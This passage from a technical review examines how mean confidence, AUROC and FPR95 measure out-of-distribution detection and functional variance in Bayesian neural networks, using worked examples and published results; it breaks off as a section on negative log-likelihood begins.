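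Model B is in fact model A with temperature scaling, because a functional variance that is the same on every input divides every logit by the same constant $T$:

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \pi v/8} = \sqrt{1 + 10\pi/8} \approx 2.22$$

Dividing model A's logits by 2.22 reproduces every number in model B's column. Model B's variance therefore has the same effect on predictions as a single constant, which is easy to add to an ordinary network. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the inputs by confidence, so both models have the same AUROC. With more classes, the equivalence holds under the extended probit approximation if the variance is also the same for every logit.

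Temperature scaling is therefore the natural baseline for any claim about OOD confidence. If a BNN lowers mean confidence less than a suitable temperature does, the reduction is not evidence of useful functional variance.

### What happens far from the training data

The best theoretical case for functional variance concerns inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, an ordinary ReLU network's largest softmax probability approaches 1. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between logits grow linearly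 with $\delta$. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because the gaps still grow after the logits are divided by a constant.

Kristiadi and colleagues asked what a Gaussian over the weights changes, for two classes and with the linearised formula. In the outermost region the mean logit is roughly $a\delta$ for some number $a$. The derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights also grow in proportion to $\delta$, so the functional variance is roughly $b\delta^2$. The two growth rates cancel in the formula:

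$$\frac{|a|\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b \delta^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|a|}{\sqrt{\pi b/8}} \quad \text{as } \delta \to \infty$$

The confidence approaches a constant below 1. They proved this for a Gaussian over all the weights, and also for a Gaussian over the last layer alone, where the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, which is the posterior variance in its narrowest direction. The title includes the phrase "even just a bit" because a Bayesian last layer on fixed features is enough.

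However, the limit can be far from one half. If the mean logit is $4\delta$ and the functional variance is $\delta^2$, the limit is 0.998, which satisfies the theorem but is useless in practice. With the same mean and a variance of $16\delta^2$, the limit is 0.831. The logit's standard deviation would have to be about four times its mean to bring the limit down to 0.6.

Confidence may not fall as an input moves away from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for networks without bias terms, confidence rises towards the limit once the input has reached the outermost region. The theorem gives only an upper bound on confidence, so a network can be more confident far from the data than near it.

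The result does not require a good posterior, because it holds for any Gaussian over the weights, Bayesian or not. In an appendix, Kristiadi and colleagues tried an isotropic Gaussian over the last layer and chose the Gaussian's width by cross-validation. Confidence far from the training data was again a constant below 1, but predictions near the data lacked the structure that a Laplace approximation gave them. Low confidence far from the data is therefore weak evidence that an approximation resembles the true posterior.

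Widening the prior can lower the limit that confidence approaches far from the training data. For the Laplace approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence never rises as the prior variance grows. But confidence also falls on ordinary test data, so the prior variance needs careful tuning.

### Adding infinitely many features

If the variance grew faster than $\delta^2$, the terms in the formula would no longer cancel, and the ratio would go to zero and the confidence to one half. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the slow growth to the finite number of ReLU units in a network. A Bayesian linear model with infinitely many ReLU features, spaced evenly along the input axis, becomes a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) whose variance grows with the cube of the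 distance.

Their method adds a random function from this Gaussian process to each logit of an already trained BNN. The process has mean zero, so the mean logits do not change. Its variance is almost zero near the origin, where centring and scaling place the training data, so predictions there barely change. Far from the origin, the added variance dominates. Under linearisation and the extended probit approximation, they proved that the confidence then approaches exactly $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

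The table follows an input whose mean logit is $4\delta$ as it moves away from the data:

| Scale $\delta$ | No variance | Variance $\delta^2$ | Variance $16\delta^2$ | Variance $16\delta^2 + \delta^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.815 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.831 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.831 | 0.644 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.831 | 0.516 |

Only the cubic term makes the confidence fall steadily. The fall is slow, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ inside the sigmoid, and the term has almost no effect on inputs near the data. The researchers therefore also applied the construction to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the training images even though its pixel values are ordinary. On four image datasets, this version detected OOD images better than the last-layer Laplace approximation it extends. Tuning it with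 OOD images improved detection further but slightly worsened calibration on ordinary test data.

The added variance is a prior term that the training data hardly affect. Near-uniform confidence from such a method shows that the added term works as designed, but it doesn't measure how good the approximation is for the network's own weights.

### Certainty that settles at a fixed level

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same geometry. It proves that the uncertainty of a ReLU classifier converges to a fixed score as a single input feature, such as a blood value in a medical record, grows without limit. The proof covers the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information between prediction and weights, which measures disagreement between sampled networks.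 It also covers averages over several networks, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which samples networks by randomly switching off units.

As the feature grows, each sampled network eventually stays inside one of its own unbounded regions, where its logits go to plus or minus infinity and its softmax output approaches a constant. The average over a fixed number of sampled networks therefore approaches a constant too. The proof assumes that every logit depends on the growing feature in the region where the network ends up. This assumption fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis.

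This result is compatible with that of Kristiadi and colleagues because both describe a plateau, which Kristiadi and colleagues stress is below 1, while Ulmer and Cinà stress that uncertainty stops rising with distance. Far from the training data, each sampled network typically becomes completely certain of one class, so the averaged probability is the share of networks that choose it. If all four networks in an ensemble choose "cat", the confidence tends to 1, and if they split two against two, it tends to 0.5. In the example with mean $4\delta$ and variance $16\delta^2$, a linear model has a positive logit in 84% of the samples, so the exact limit is 0.84, close to the 0.831 from the probit formula.

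Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. Their theorem alone does not establish this, because it leaves open how high the confidence plateau is. If ordinary test data has a confidence of 0.95, OOD inputs are easy to distinguish when the plateau is at 0.6 but not when it is at 0.99. The theorem does rule out uncertainty that keeps growing as inputs become less like the training data. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset, a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large areas of constant certainty beyond the data. These areas were smaller for an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse, which fits the explanation in terms of disagreement.

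More recent evidence from small networks mostly supports this. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared uncertainty estimates in binary classification and found that every fully connected ReLU model gave probabilities near 0 or 1 on OOD data. Two nonparametric Bayesian models, a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, gave probabilities around 0.5.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, which is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, that best prediction gives every class the same probability. An ordinary network with no functional variance can therefore have low confidence on natural OOD images, which also weakens the usual reading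 of mean confidence. This is consistent with the theorem about scaled inputs, because an image with pixel values in the normal range can be very strange without being far away in the theorem's sense.

### Confidence on real image datasets

Kristiadi and colleagues tested their ideas in 2020 on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. For SVHN as OOD data they report these values, all in percent and averaged over ten trials:

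| Method | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on SVHN | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 97.1 | 62.5 | 34.6 | 95.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.4 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 96.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.8 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 96.4 |
| Kronecker Laplace, all layers | 86.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 94.8 |

Confidence on SVHN falls from the top of the table to the bottom and is lowest for the Kronecker version, which also has the lowest AUROC. Its confidence on CIFAR-10 is more than 10 points below the MAP network's, so part of its drop on SVHN is a general drop in confidence, as in model B. Last-layer Laplace has the largest difference in confidence between the two datasets and the best AUROC, although its AUROC is only 0.6 points higher than the MAP network's.

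The MAP network has no functional variance, yet its confidence was almost 35 points lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, which also adds no functional variance, lowered SVHN confidence by another 8 points. Most of the difference between 97.1 and 45.9 can therefore be explained without Bayesian inference.

Mean confidence and AUROC gave more sharply different rankings in the 2021 comparison by Daxberger and colleagues. Averaged over three OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, variational inference had a much lower mean confidence than the MAP network (58.8 against 76.1) but a worse AUROC (88.7 against 92.1). A deep ensemble had the best AUROC, 94.0, but its mean confidence was 65.4, so ranking the methods by lowest mean confidence would have put variational inference ahead of it.

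Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the theory directly, with images of uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. Such inputs are no longer images in any normal sense, but they are a fair test of a theorem about great distances. The theorem covers two classes, and these experiments used networks with ten or more:

| Training data | Method | Confidence on scaled noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MAP network | 98.7 | 10.9 |
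| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer Laplace | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kronecker Laplace | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| MNIST | MAP network | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Last-layer Laplace | 99.9 | 9.6 |
| MNIST | Kronecker Laplace | 55.6 | 97.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the MAP network was more confident about noise than about most real test images, which is why its AUROC was far below 50. Last-layer Laplace almost completely fixed this, lowering confidence on noise to nearly the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes. On MNIST, last-layer Laplace failed as badly as the MAP network.

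Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the MNIST posterior was too narrow, perhaps because of the architecture and the training procedure. This fits their bound, because when the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance is tiny, the fraction inside the sigmoid is huge and the upper limit on confidence is almost 1. The MNIST result is therefore consistent with the theorem, and shows that the theorem guarantees little about any particular network.

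In the two-class experiments, last-layer Laplace lowered the confidence on scaled noise from 98.9 to 50.6 for the two CIFAR-10 classes that were hardest to tell apart, which is almost ideal. But it also lowered the confidence on ordinary test images of those classes from 96.3 to 76.4. Whether this second drop is a flaw depends on how often the network classified those images correctly, which confidence doesn't measure.

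### Which readings are informative

Mean confidence on unseen (OOD) classes is weak evidence about functional variance by itself. Comparing it with mean confidence on ID test data helps, because a general softening of the predictions lowers both. Even the difference between them is not enough, because the MAP network's confidence falls by 35 points from ID to OOD data although it has no functional variance.

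A stricter check is to match a temperature baseline on the ID data first. In the running example, model C has a variance of 1 on every daylight photograph, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.18. With that temperature, model A has the same mean confidence in daylight as model C, 0.895, but at night its mean confidence is 0.845 and model C's is 0.697. This gap of about 15 points comes entirely from model C's functional variance being higher at night than in daylight. Model B fails the check because no gap is left after matching.

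In Kristiadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the temperature baseline was not matched to last-layer Laplace on ID test confidence, which was 95.4% for the baseline and 92.8% for Laplace. A higher temperature would have narrowed the gap on SVHN, but the published numbers are not enough to determine by how much. Matching is easiest to interpret for methods that keep the MAP network's mean logits, as the linearised Laplace approximation does. Ensembles and variational methods also change the mean logits, so a gap that remains after matching may come from the changed means or from functional variance.

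Some recent methods are designed to produce model C's pattern. Miani's thesis proposes a posterior with variance only in weight directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. In the linearised model, this posterior cannot soften predictions on the training inputs, so any confidence it removes comes from disagreement away from the training data. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models. The matching step is nearly automatic on the training set, but it still needs checking on ordinary test images because they are new inputs.

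On shifted inputs whose labels still belong to the known classes, confidence should match accuracy, so lower confidence is not always better. In the running example, the network is right about two of the four night photographs, so all three models are too confident, and model C, at 0.697, comes closest to the accuracy of 0.5. If all four photographs had been cats, the network would have been right every time with the same logits, and even model A's confidence of 0.866 would have been too low. Model C would then have been the worst of the three, although its functional variance would be unchanged.

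Within a single dataset, variance also lowers confidence in both correct and incorrect labels, because the model has no information about which are wrong. Model C's confidence drops by 17 points for the correctly labelled cat with logit 4.5 and by 21 points for the mislabelled dog with logit 3.5.

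## AUROC for telling in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution (ID) input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every confidence without reordering the inputs leaves it unchanged. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, gives the usual reason for applying AUROC to BNNs: inputs from a distribution the model has never seen are the clearest case of ignorance, so uncertainty about the model should be higher there than on familiar data.

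### The ROC curve and the area under it

A detector accepts an input as ID if its score, such as the confidence, is above a threshold, and otherwise flags it as OOD. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts) and a false positive rate (the share of OOD inputs that it accepts). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it equals a count over pairs, with $s_i$ for the scores of the ID inputs and $s_j$ for those of the OOD inputs:

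$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{ID}}\, N_{\text{OOD}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{ID}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{OOD}}} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

A tie counts as one half. An AUROC of 1 means that every ID input scores higher than every OOD input, while random scores would give 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to get the higher scores.

The running example has four daylight and four night photographs, so there are 16 daylight-night pairs. The table shows how many night photographs each daylight photograph outranks.

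| Daylight photograph | Models A and B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Logit 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Logit 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Logit 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10 of 16** | **14 of 16** |
| **AUROC** | **0.625** | **0.875** |

The area under the curve is the same number. As the threshold falls, model A accepts daylight and night photographs alternately, starting with a daylight one. Its curve therefore has four steps, each 0.25 wide, at heights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the area is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.625.

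### When functional variance changes the order

Model B has the same AUROC as model A because its uniform variance divides every logit by the same constant. More generally, applying one strictly increasing function to all of a method's scores cannot change their order, as Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) state in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*. A binary classifier can therefore have a lot of functional variance and the same AUROC as the MAP network.

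Model C does better because its variance is 20 at night and only 1 in daylight. The daylight photograph with logit 4 ranks above the night photograph with logit 4.5 once the night variance exceeds about 2, but the daylight photograph with logit 1 ranks above the night photograph with logit 3.5 only when the night variance exceeds 40.

Between those points AUROC doesn't change. If the night variance rises from 12 to 40, mean confidence at night falls from 0.73 to 0.65, but AUROC stays at 0.875. AUROC shows whether variance differs enough between the two sets to reorder inputs, but it is a poor measure of the amount of variance. If the variances were reversed, with 20 in daylight and 1 at night, only 3 of the 16 pairs would be in the right order and AUROC would be 0.19.

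Results on real networks can look like model B's. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023), in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a last-layer Laplace approximation with a Kronecker-factored covariance on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 88.02 on near-OOD data and 90.73 on far-OOD data, nearly the same as the 88.03 and 90.73 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network. Variance that is close to zero, or nearly the same on every input, would produce such a match.

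Zhdanov and colleagues then replaced the curvature of the loss with an identity matrix. The covariance now depended on the data only through one tuned number, but AUROC rose to 90.01 and 92.50. This approximation discards most of the information the training data provide about the weights, so its higher AUROC does not show that it is closer to the true posterior.

### Why the invariance is only approximate with many classes

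With more than two classes, dividing all logits by the same constant can change how inputs rank by softmax confidence, because confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others.

Suppose a ten-class network has a top logit that leads one rival by 1 and the other eight by 20 on photograph X. On photograph Y, the top logit leads all nine rivals by 3.5. The confidences are 0.73 for X and 0.79 for Y. Dividing the logits by 2 changes them to 0.62 for X and 0.39 for Y, because all nine of Y's small probabilities grow. If X is an ID photograph of a cat that might be a dog, and Y is OOD, the division puts the pair in the right order without any difference in functional variance between them.

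On real data, temperature scaling can account for a sizeable part of a method's gain in AUROC. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kristiadi and colleagues, temperature scaling alone achieved half of last-layer Laplace's improvement in AUROC on SVHN. Evaluations with many classes should therefore compare a BNN's AUROC with that of both the raw network and a temperature-scaled one.

### Which score to rank

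AUROC needs one number per input, and a BNN offers several:

- **Confidence** also goes by the name of maximum softmax probability.
- **Predictive entropy** is the entropy of the predictive distribution. With two classes it always gives the same order as confidence.
- **Mutual information** between the prediction and the weights is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual sampled networks. It is large only if the networks disagree.
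- **The maximum expected logit** is the largest logit after averaging the logits over the sampled networks.

Mutual information is

$$I(y; w \mid x) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p(y \mid x, w_s)\right] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H\bigl[p(y \mid x, w_s)\bigr]$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The table applies all four scores to photographs from the first section, with the dog logit fixed at 0.

| Photograph | Sampled cat logits | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Expected logit |
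|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | 2.8, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Pizza | −1, 1, 5, 7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Blurred animal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Disputed photograph | −5, −5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0 |

Mutual information, unlike confidence and entropy, distinguishes the blurred animal, which is ambiguous, from the disputed photograph, on which the networks' predictions differ. The expected logit is the same for the cat and the pizza because averaging the logits removes their spread. A high AUROC for expected logits is therefore not evidence of functional variance, although the mean can still differ from the MAP network's logit.

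Mutual information is the score closest to functional variance. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the variance of a class probability with mean $\mu_k$ can't exceed $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, so it must vanish as the mean approaches 0 or 1, however much the networks' logits disagree. They propose dividing each class's variance by $2\mu_k$. The sum over classes approximates mutual information, and the individual terms show which classes the networks disagree about. In their experiments this sum had the highest AUROC, but the quality of the posterior approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

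Mutual information can also fail because the sampled networks are too alike. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* that several last layers trained on the same features tend to converge to nearly the same function, which leaves hardly any disagreement for ranking inputs. On CIFAR-10 classes left out of training, mutual information from such an ensemble had an AUROC of only 0.646 with a small convolutional network and 0.746 with a WideResNet. Penalising correlated activations instead of similar weights made the last layers disagree more and raised AUROC on SVHN from 0.892 to 0.912 with a ResNet-18.

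### A comparison with small training sets

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares these scores on small training sets, where Bayesian methods should help most. For MNIST, Raina and Schmah trained a small convolutional network with mean-field variational inference on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 images and a ResNet-18 whose prior came from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each BNN prediction used 500 posterior samples. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets.

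| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 73.3 | 90.5 |
| Predictive entropy, BNN | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Mutual information, BNN | 90.4 | 68.7 |
| Maximum logit, ordinary network | 50.4 | 90.7 |
| Maximum expected logit, BNN | 93.5 | 92.6 |

On MNIST, the BNN's predictive entropy beat the ordinary network's entropy by more than 18 points. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from pretrained weights, the lead was less than one point.

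The BNN was also the better classifier, which complicates the comparison. With 1,000 MNIST images, its accuracy was 95.2%, against 88.3% for the ordinary network. Accuracy can't explain the whole AUROC gap, because with 5,000 images the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, and the BNN's entropy still gave an AUROC 16 points higher. But the ordinary network was a weak baseline because Raina and Schmah trained it by maximum likelihood. Weight decay and a fitted temperature might have closed part of the gap.

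The CIFAR-10 results fit poorly with the claim that functional variance detects OOD inputs. The expected logit, which ignores variation across posterior samples, was the best score, and mutual information, which depends only on disagreement between those samples, was the worst. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information did well on MNIST with a more flexible one. That explanation remains untested because the network, data and pretraining also differed between the two experiments.

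### High AUROC with confident errors

A high AUROC does not show that a model avoids misclassifying unseen data with high confidence, although Uppal and colleagues interpret it that way. If every ID input has a confidence of 0.999 and every OOD input 0.99, AUROC is a perfect 1, but the network assigns 0.99 confidence to a wrong label on every OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier came close to this. It was overconfident on noise, but its confidence scores still separated noise from digits well.

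A model can also have a high AUROC while making a few very confident errors on OOD inputs. Suppose all ID inputs have a confidence of 0.9, 95% of the OOD inputs have 0.3, and the remaining 5% have 1.0. AUROC is 0.95, even though the model gives that 5% a wrong label with complete confidence. Researchers who want to rule out confident errors should report the share of OOD inputs above a fixed confidence, such as 0.9.

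Large functional variance does not prevent such errors if all the sampled networks predict the same class. With sampled cat logits of 8, 10, 20 and 30, the functional variance is 77, but the average probability of "cat" is 0.9999. This input would rank above an ordinary daylight cat with a logit of 5 and a confidence of 0.993.

In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. In 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 8 is enough. All inputs with a confidence of 1 tie, and AUROC counts each tied pair of an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution input as one half, even if the logits would have separated them. Code that breaks ties by storage order can give an AUROC that is too high or too low. Ranking by the summed probability of all the other classes avoids the problem, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near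 0 than just below 1.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) mentions an alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. AUTC averages the false positive and false negative rates over all thresholds, so it improves as the ID and OOD scores move further apart. For confidences, it equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the mean ID confidence minus the mean OOD confidence, so lower is better. In the running example, AUTC is 0.48 for models A and B and 0.40 for model C. Because AUTC only restates the difference in mean confidence, it has the same weakness, which is that the difference can also be large for an ordinary network.

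### The false positive rate at 95% recall

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

With four daylight photographs, 95% recall requires accepting all four. Model A's threshold must therefore drop to 0.731, the confidence of its least certain daylight photograph. Three of the four night photographs also pass at that threshold, so its FPR95 is 75%. Model C's threshold is 0.700, and two night photographs pass, so its FPR95 is 50%.

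Raina and Schmah note that papers differ in which class they call "positive". They count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Under this definition, model A's FPR95 stays at 75%, but model C's drops to 25%. AUROC is the same under both definitions. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

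The choice also determines which errors affect the FPR95. In the example where 5% of OOD inputs have a confidence of 1.0, Raina and Schmah's definition gives an FPR95 of zero, because it allows the detector to miss 5% of OOD inputs and these are the ones it misses. The definition that accepts 95% of ID inputs gives an FPR95 of 5%.

AUROC and FPR95 can lead to very different conclusions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Raina and Schmah, the BNN's predictive entropy on CIFAR-100 and its mutual information on a set of texture images had almost the same FPR95, 53.5% and 54.9%, but their AUROCs were 83.4 and 56.4. Ties can even raise FPR95 to 100% when AUROC is high. If more than 5% of the OOD inputs have a mutual information of exactly zero, a detector must flag every input to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

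### Rare OOD inputs and the choice of test set

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes for detection in reinforcement learning. This makes results comparable across test sets of different sizes, but *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can overstate detection performance when OOD inputs are rare.

AUROC does not depend on the share of inputs that are OOD, even though that share affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. If half of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 4,500 OOD and 250 ID inputs, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 are OOD, it flags 90 OOD and 495 ID inputs, so 15% of its alarms are correct. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does depend on the share of OOD inputs, is a useful addition if that share is known.

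The choice of OOD set matters more than many differences between methods. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested predictors that return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Its ensemble version, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.911 on TinyImageNet and 0.970 on SVHN. The BNN version had 0.866 and 0.892, so the ensemble led by 4.5 points on TinyImageNet and 7.8 on SVHN. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020), an early comparison of Bayesian methods, found that AUROC fell when the ID and OOD classes overlapped even slightly.

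Detectors can also learn to recognise a particular OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a linear score on a network's features with examples from the same OOD dataset that they later tested on. Its AUROC was 98.9 for ImageNet networks and 94.5 for CIFAR-100 networks. When they fitted the score on the other OOD datasets instead, AUROC fell to 91.7 and 74.7. On CIFAR-100, the score without any fitting reached 80.8, so fitting made detection of a new dataset worse. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate AUROC in this way.

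Pretraining raises a related problem. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the images in their OOD set, ImageNet-OOD. The networks had already learned features from those classes during pretraining, so the classes were OOD only for the final classifier.

With one ID test set, AUROC against a pool of several OOD sets is a weighted average of the separate AUROCs, so a method with the highest AUROC on every set also has the highest on any mixture of them. This is not guaranteed if the ID data also fall into groups whose proportions change. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 595 pairs of uncertainty scores for detecting a language model's wrong answers on four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one score had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks, because pooled AUROC also includes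 comparisons between answers from different tasks.

### The argument that label uncertainty is the wrong signal

Li and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about an in-distribution input or confident about an OOD one.

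AUROC fell to about 0.6 on ImageNet photographs that show several classes. These photographs are familiar but ambiguous, because several labels fit each one. A better posterior shouldn't make a network confident about them, so the low AUROC is partly a result of correct behaviour.

For the opposite case, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck" with high confidence, and its confidences for dogs and real trucks overlapped entirely. They attribute this to training, which rewards only features that separate cars from trucks, so a dog with truck-like features also gets a confident "truck" label.

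They then tested fourteen networks trained on ImageNet against three OOD datasets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ranking by confidence also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Much larger networks did better, but even the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD, 48% of a set of textures and 45% of a set of plant and animal photographs.

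Li and colleagues report similar failures in language. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This is weaker evidence, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Li and colleagues recommend that a model try to answer such examples correctly, and say it need not flag them.

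One argument against Bayesian methods is that functional variance shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data almost no variance would be left, so if variance were the right signal, no inputs would be out-of-distribution, which is absurd.

The running example shows the effect. Suppose model C's functional variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training images, as it would in a simple linear model with plenty of data:

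| Training images | Variance in daylight | Variance at night | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 20 | 0.875 |
| 10 times as many | 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 100 times as many | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.625 |

The night variance is always twenty times the daylight variance, but both become too small to change the order of any pair of inputs, so AUROC returns to the MAP network's value.

The evidence from real networks is more limited. Li and colleagues found the same trend in a last-layer Laplace experiment, but it used three classes and fixed features. They argue that the conclusion also holds for deep ensembles but do not test any.

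Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion from statistical theory. Let $p_{\text{ood}}$ and $p_{\text{id}}$ be the densities of out-of-distribution and in-distribution inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. This ratio does not involve the labels, so even a perfect measure of weight uncertainty would not be the best OOD score.

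They also tested whether AUROC identifies the methods with the best uncertainty estimates. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, which makes it possible to estimate regret, the part of a model's error that better knowledge would remove. They ranked fourteen methods, including SWAG, last-layer Laplace and deep ensembles, by how well their uncertainty identified images with high regret. This ranking's correlation with the AUROC ranking was 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data. These low correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On a dataset of faces with age estimates, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD data.

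### Where the score is still useful

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that people often care more about avoiding wrong answers than about detecting new distributions. If a detector sends an ambiguous ID photograph to a person for review, AUROC counts it as a false alarm, but the user may need that review. Paplhám and colleagues note that the density ratio is not the best score when the goal is to detect both OOD inputs and the classifier's own mistakes. In that case, uncertainty about labels has a legitimate role.

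The argument from unlimited data also has little bearing on small datasets. In Raina and Schmah's experiments, the BNN's entropy beat the ordinary network's by 39 points with 500 MNIST images, 19 with 1,000 and 16 with 5,000. The lead shrinks with more data, as the argument predicts, but remains substantial at dataset sizes common in medical imaging or fault detection.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by confidence remains among the best methods, even on harder benchmarks. They also found that AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy across 54 ImageNet networks, up to about 75% accuracy. These results support using confidence as a detector in practice, but they weaken AUROC as evidence about a posterior, because a BNN that classifies better can be expected to have a higher AUROC whatever its functional variance.

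The regret results are also limited because Paplhám and colleagues could measure regret only on images with human labels, which for CIFAR-10H means ordinary test images. Their ranking shows which methods estimate uncertainty well near the training data, but it does not test the claim that functional variance grows far from the data, where images may have no human label from the known classes.

A difference in AUROC between two posteriors over the same network is still informative if they were trained on the same data and have similar accuracy. The ambiguous ID photographs and the misread dogs affect both methods, so the objection applies more to the absolute value than to the difference. If the BNN outperforms a temperature-scaled network on each OOD set separately, and also does so when mutual information is the score, larger functional variance on those sets is a reasonable explanation.

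## Negative log-likelihood on shifted data

Unlike mean confidence and AUROC, negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs correct labels, so researchers compute it on rotated and corrupted images. For $N$ labelled inputs it is

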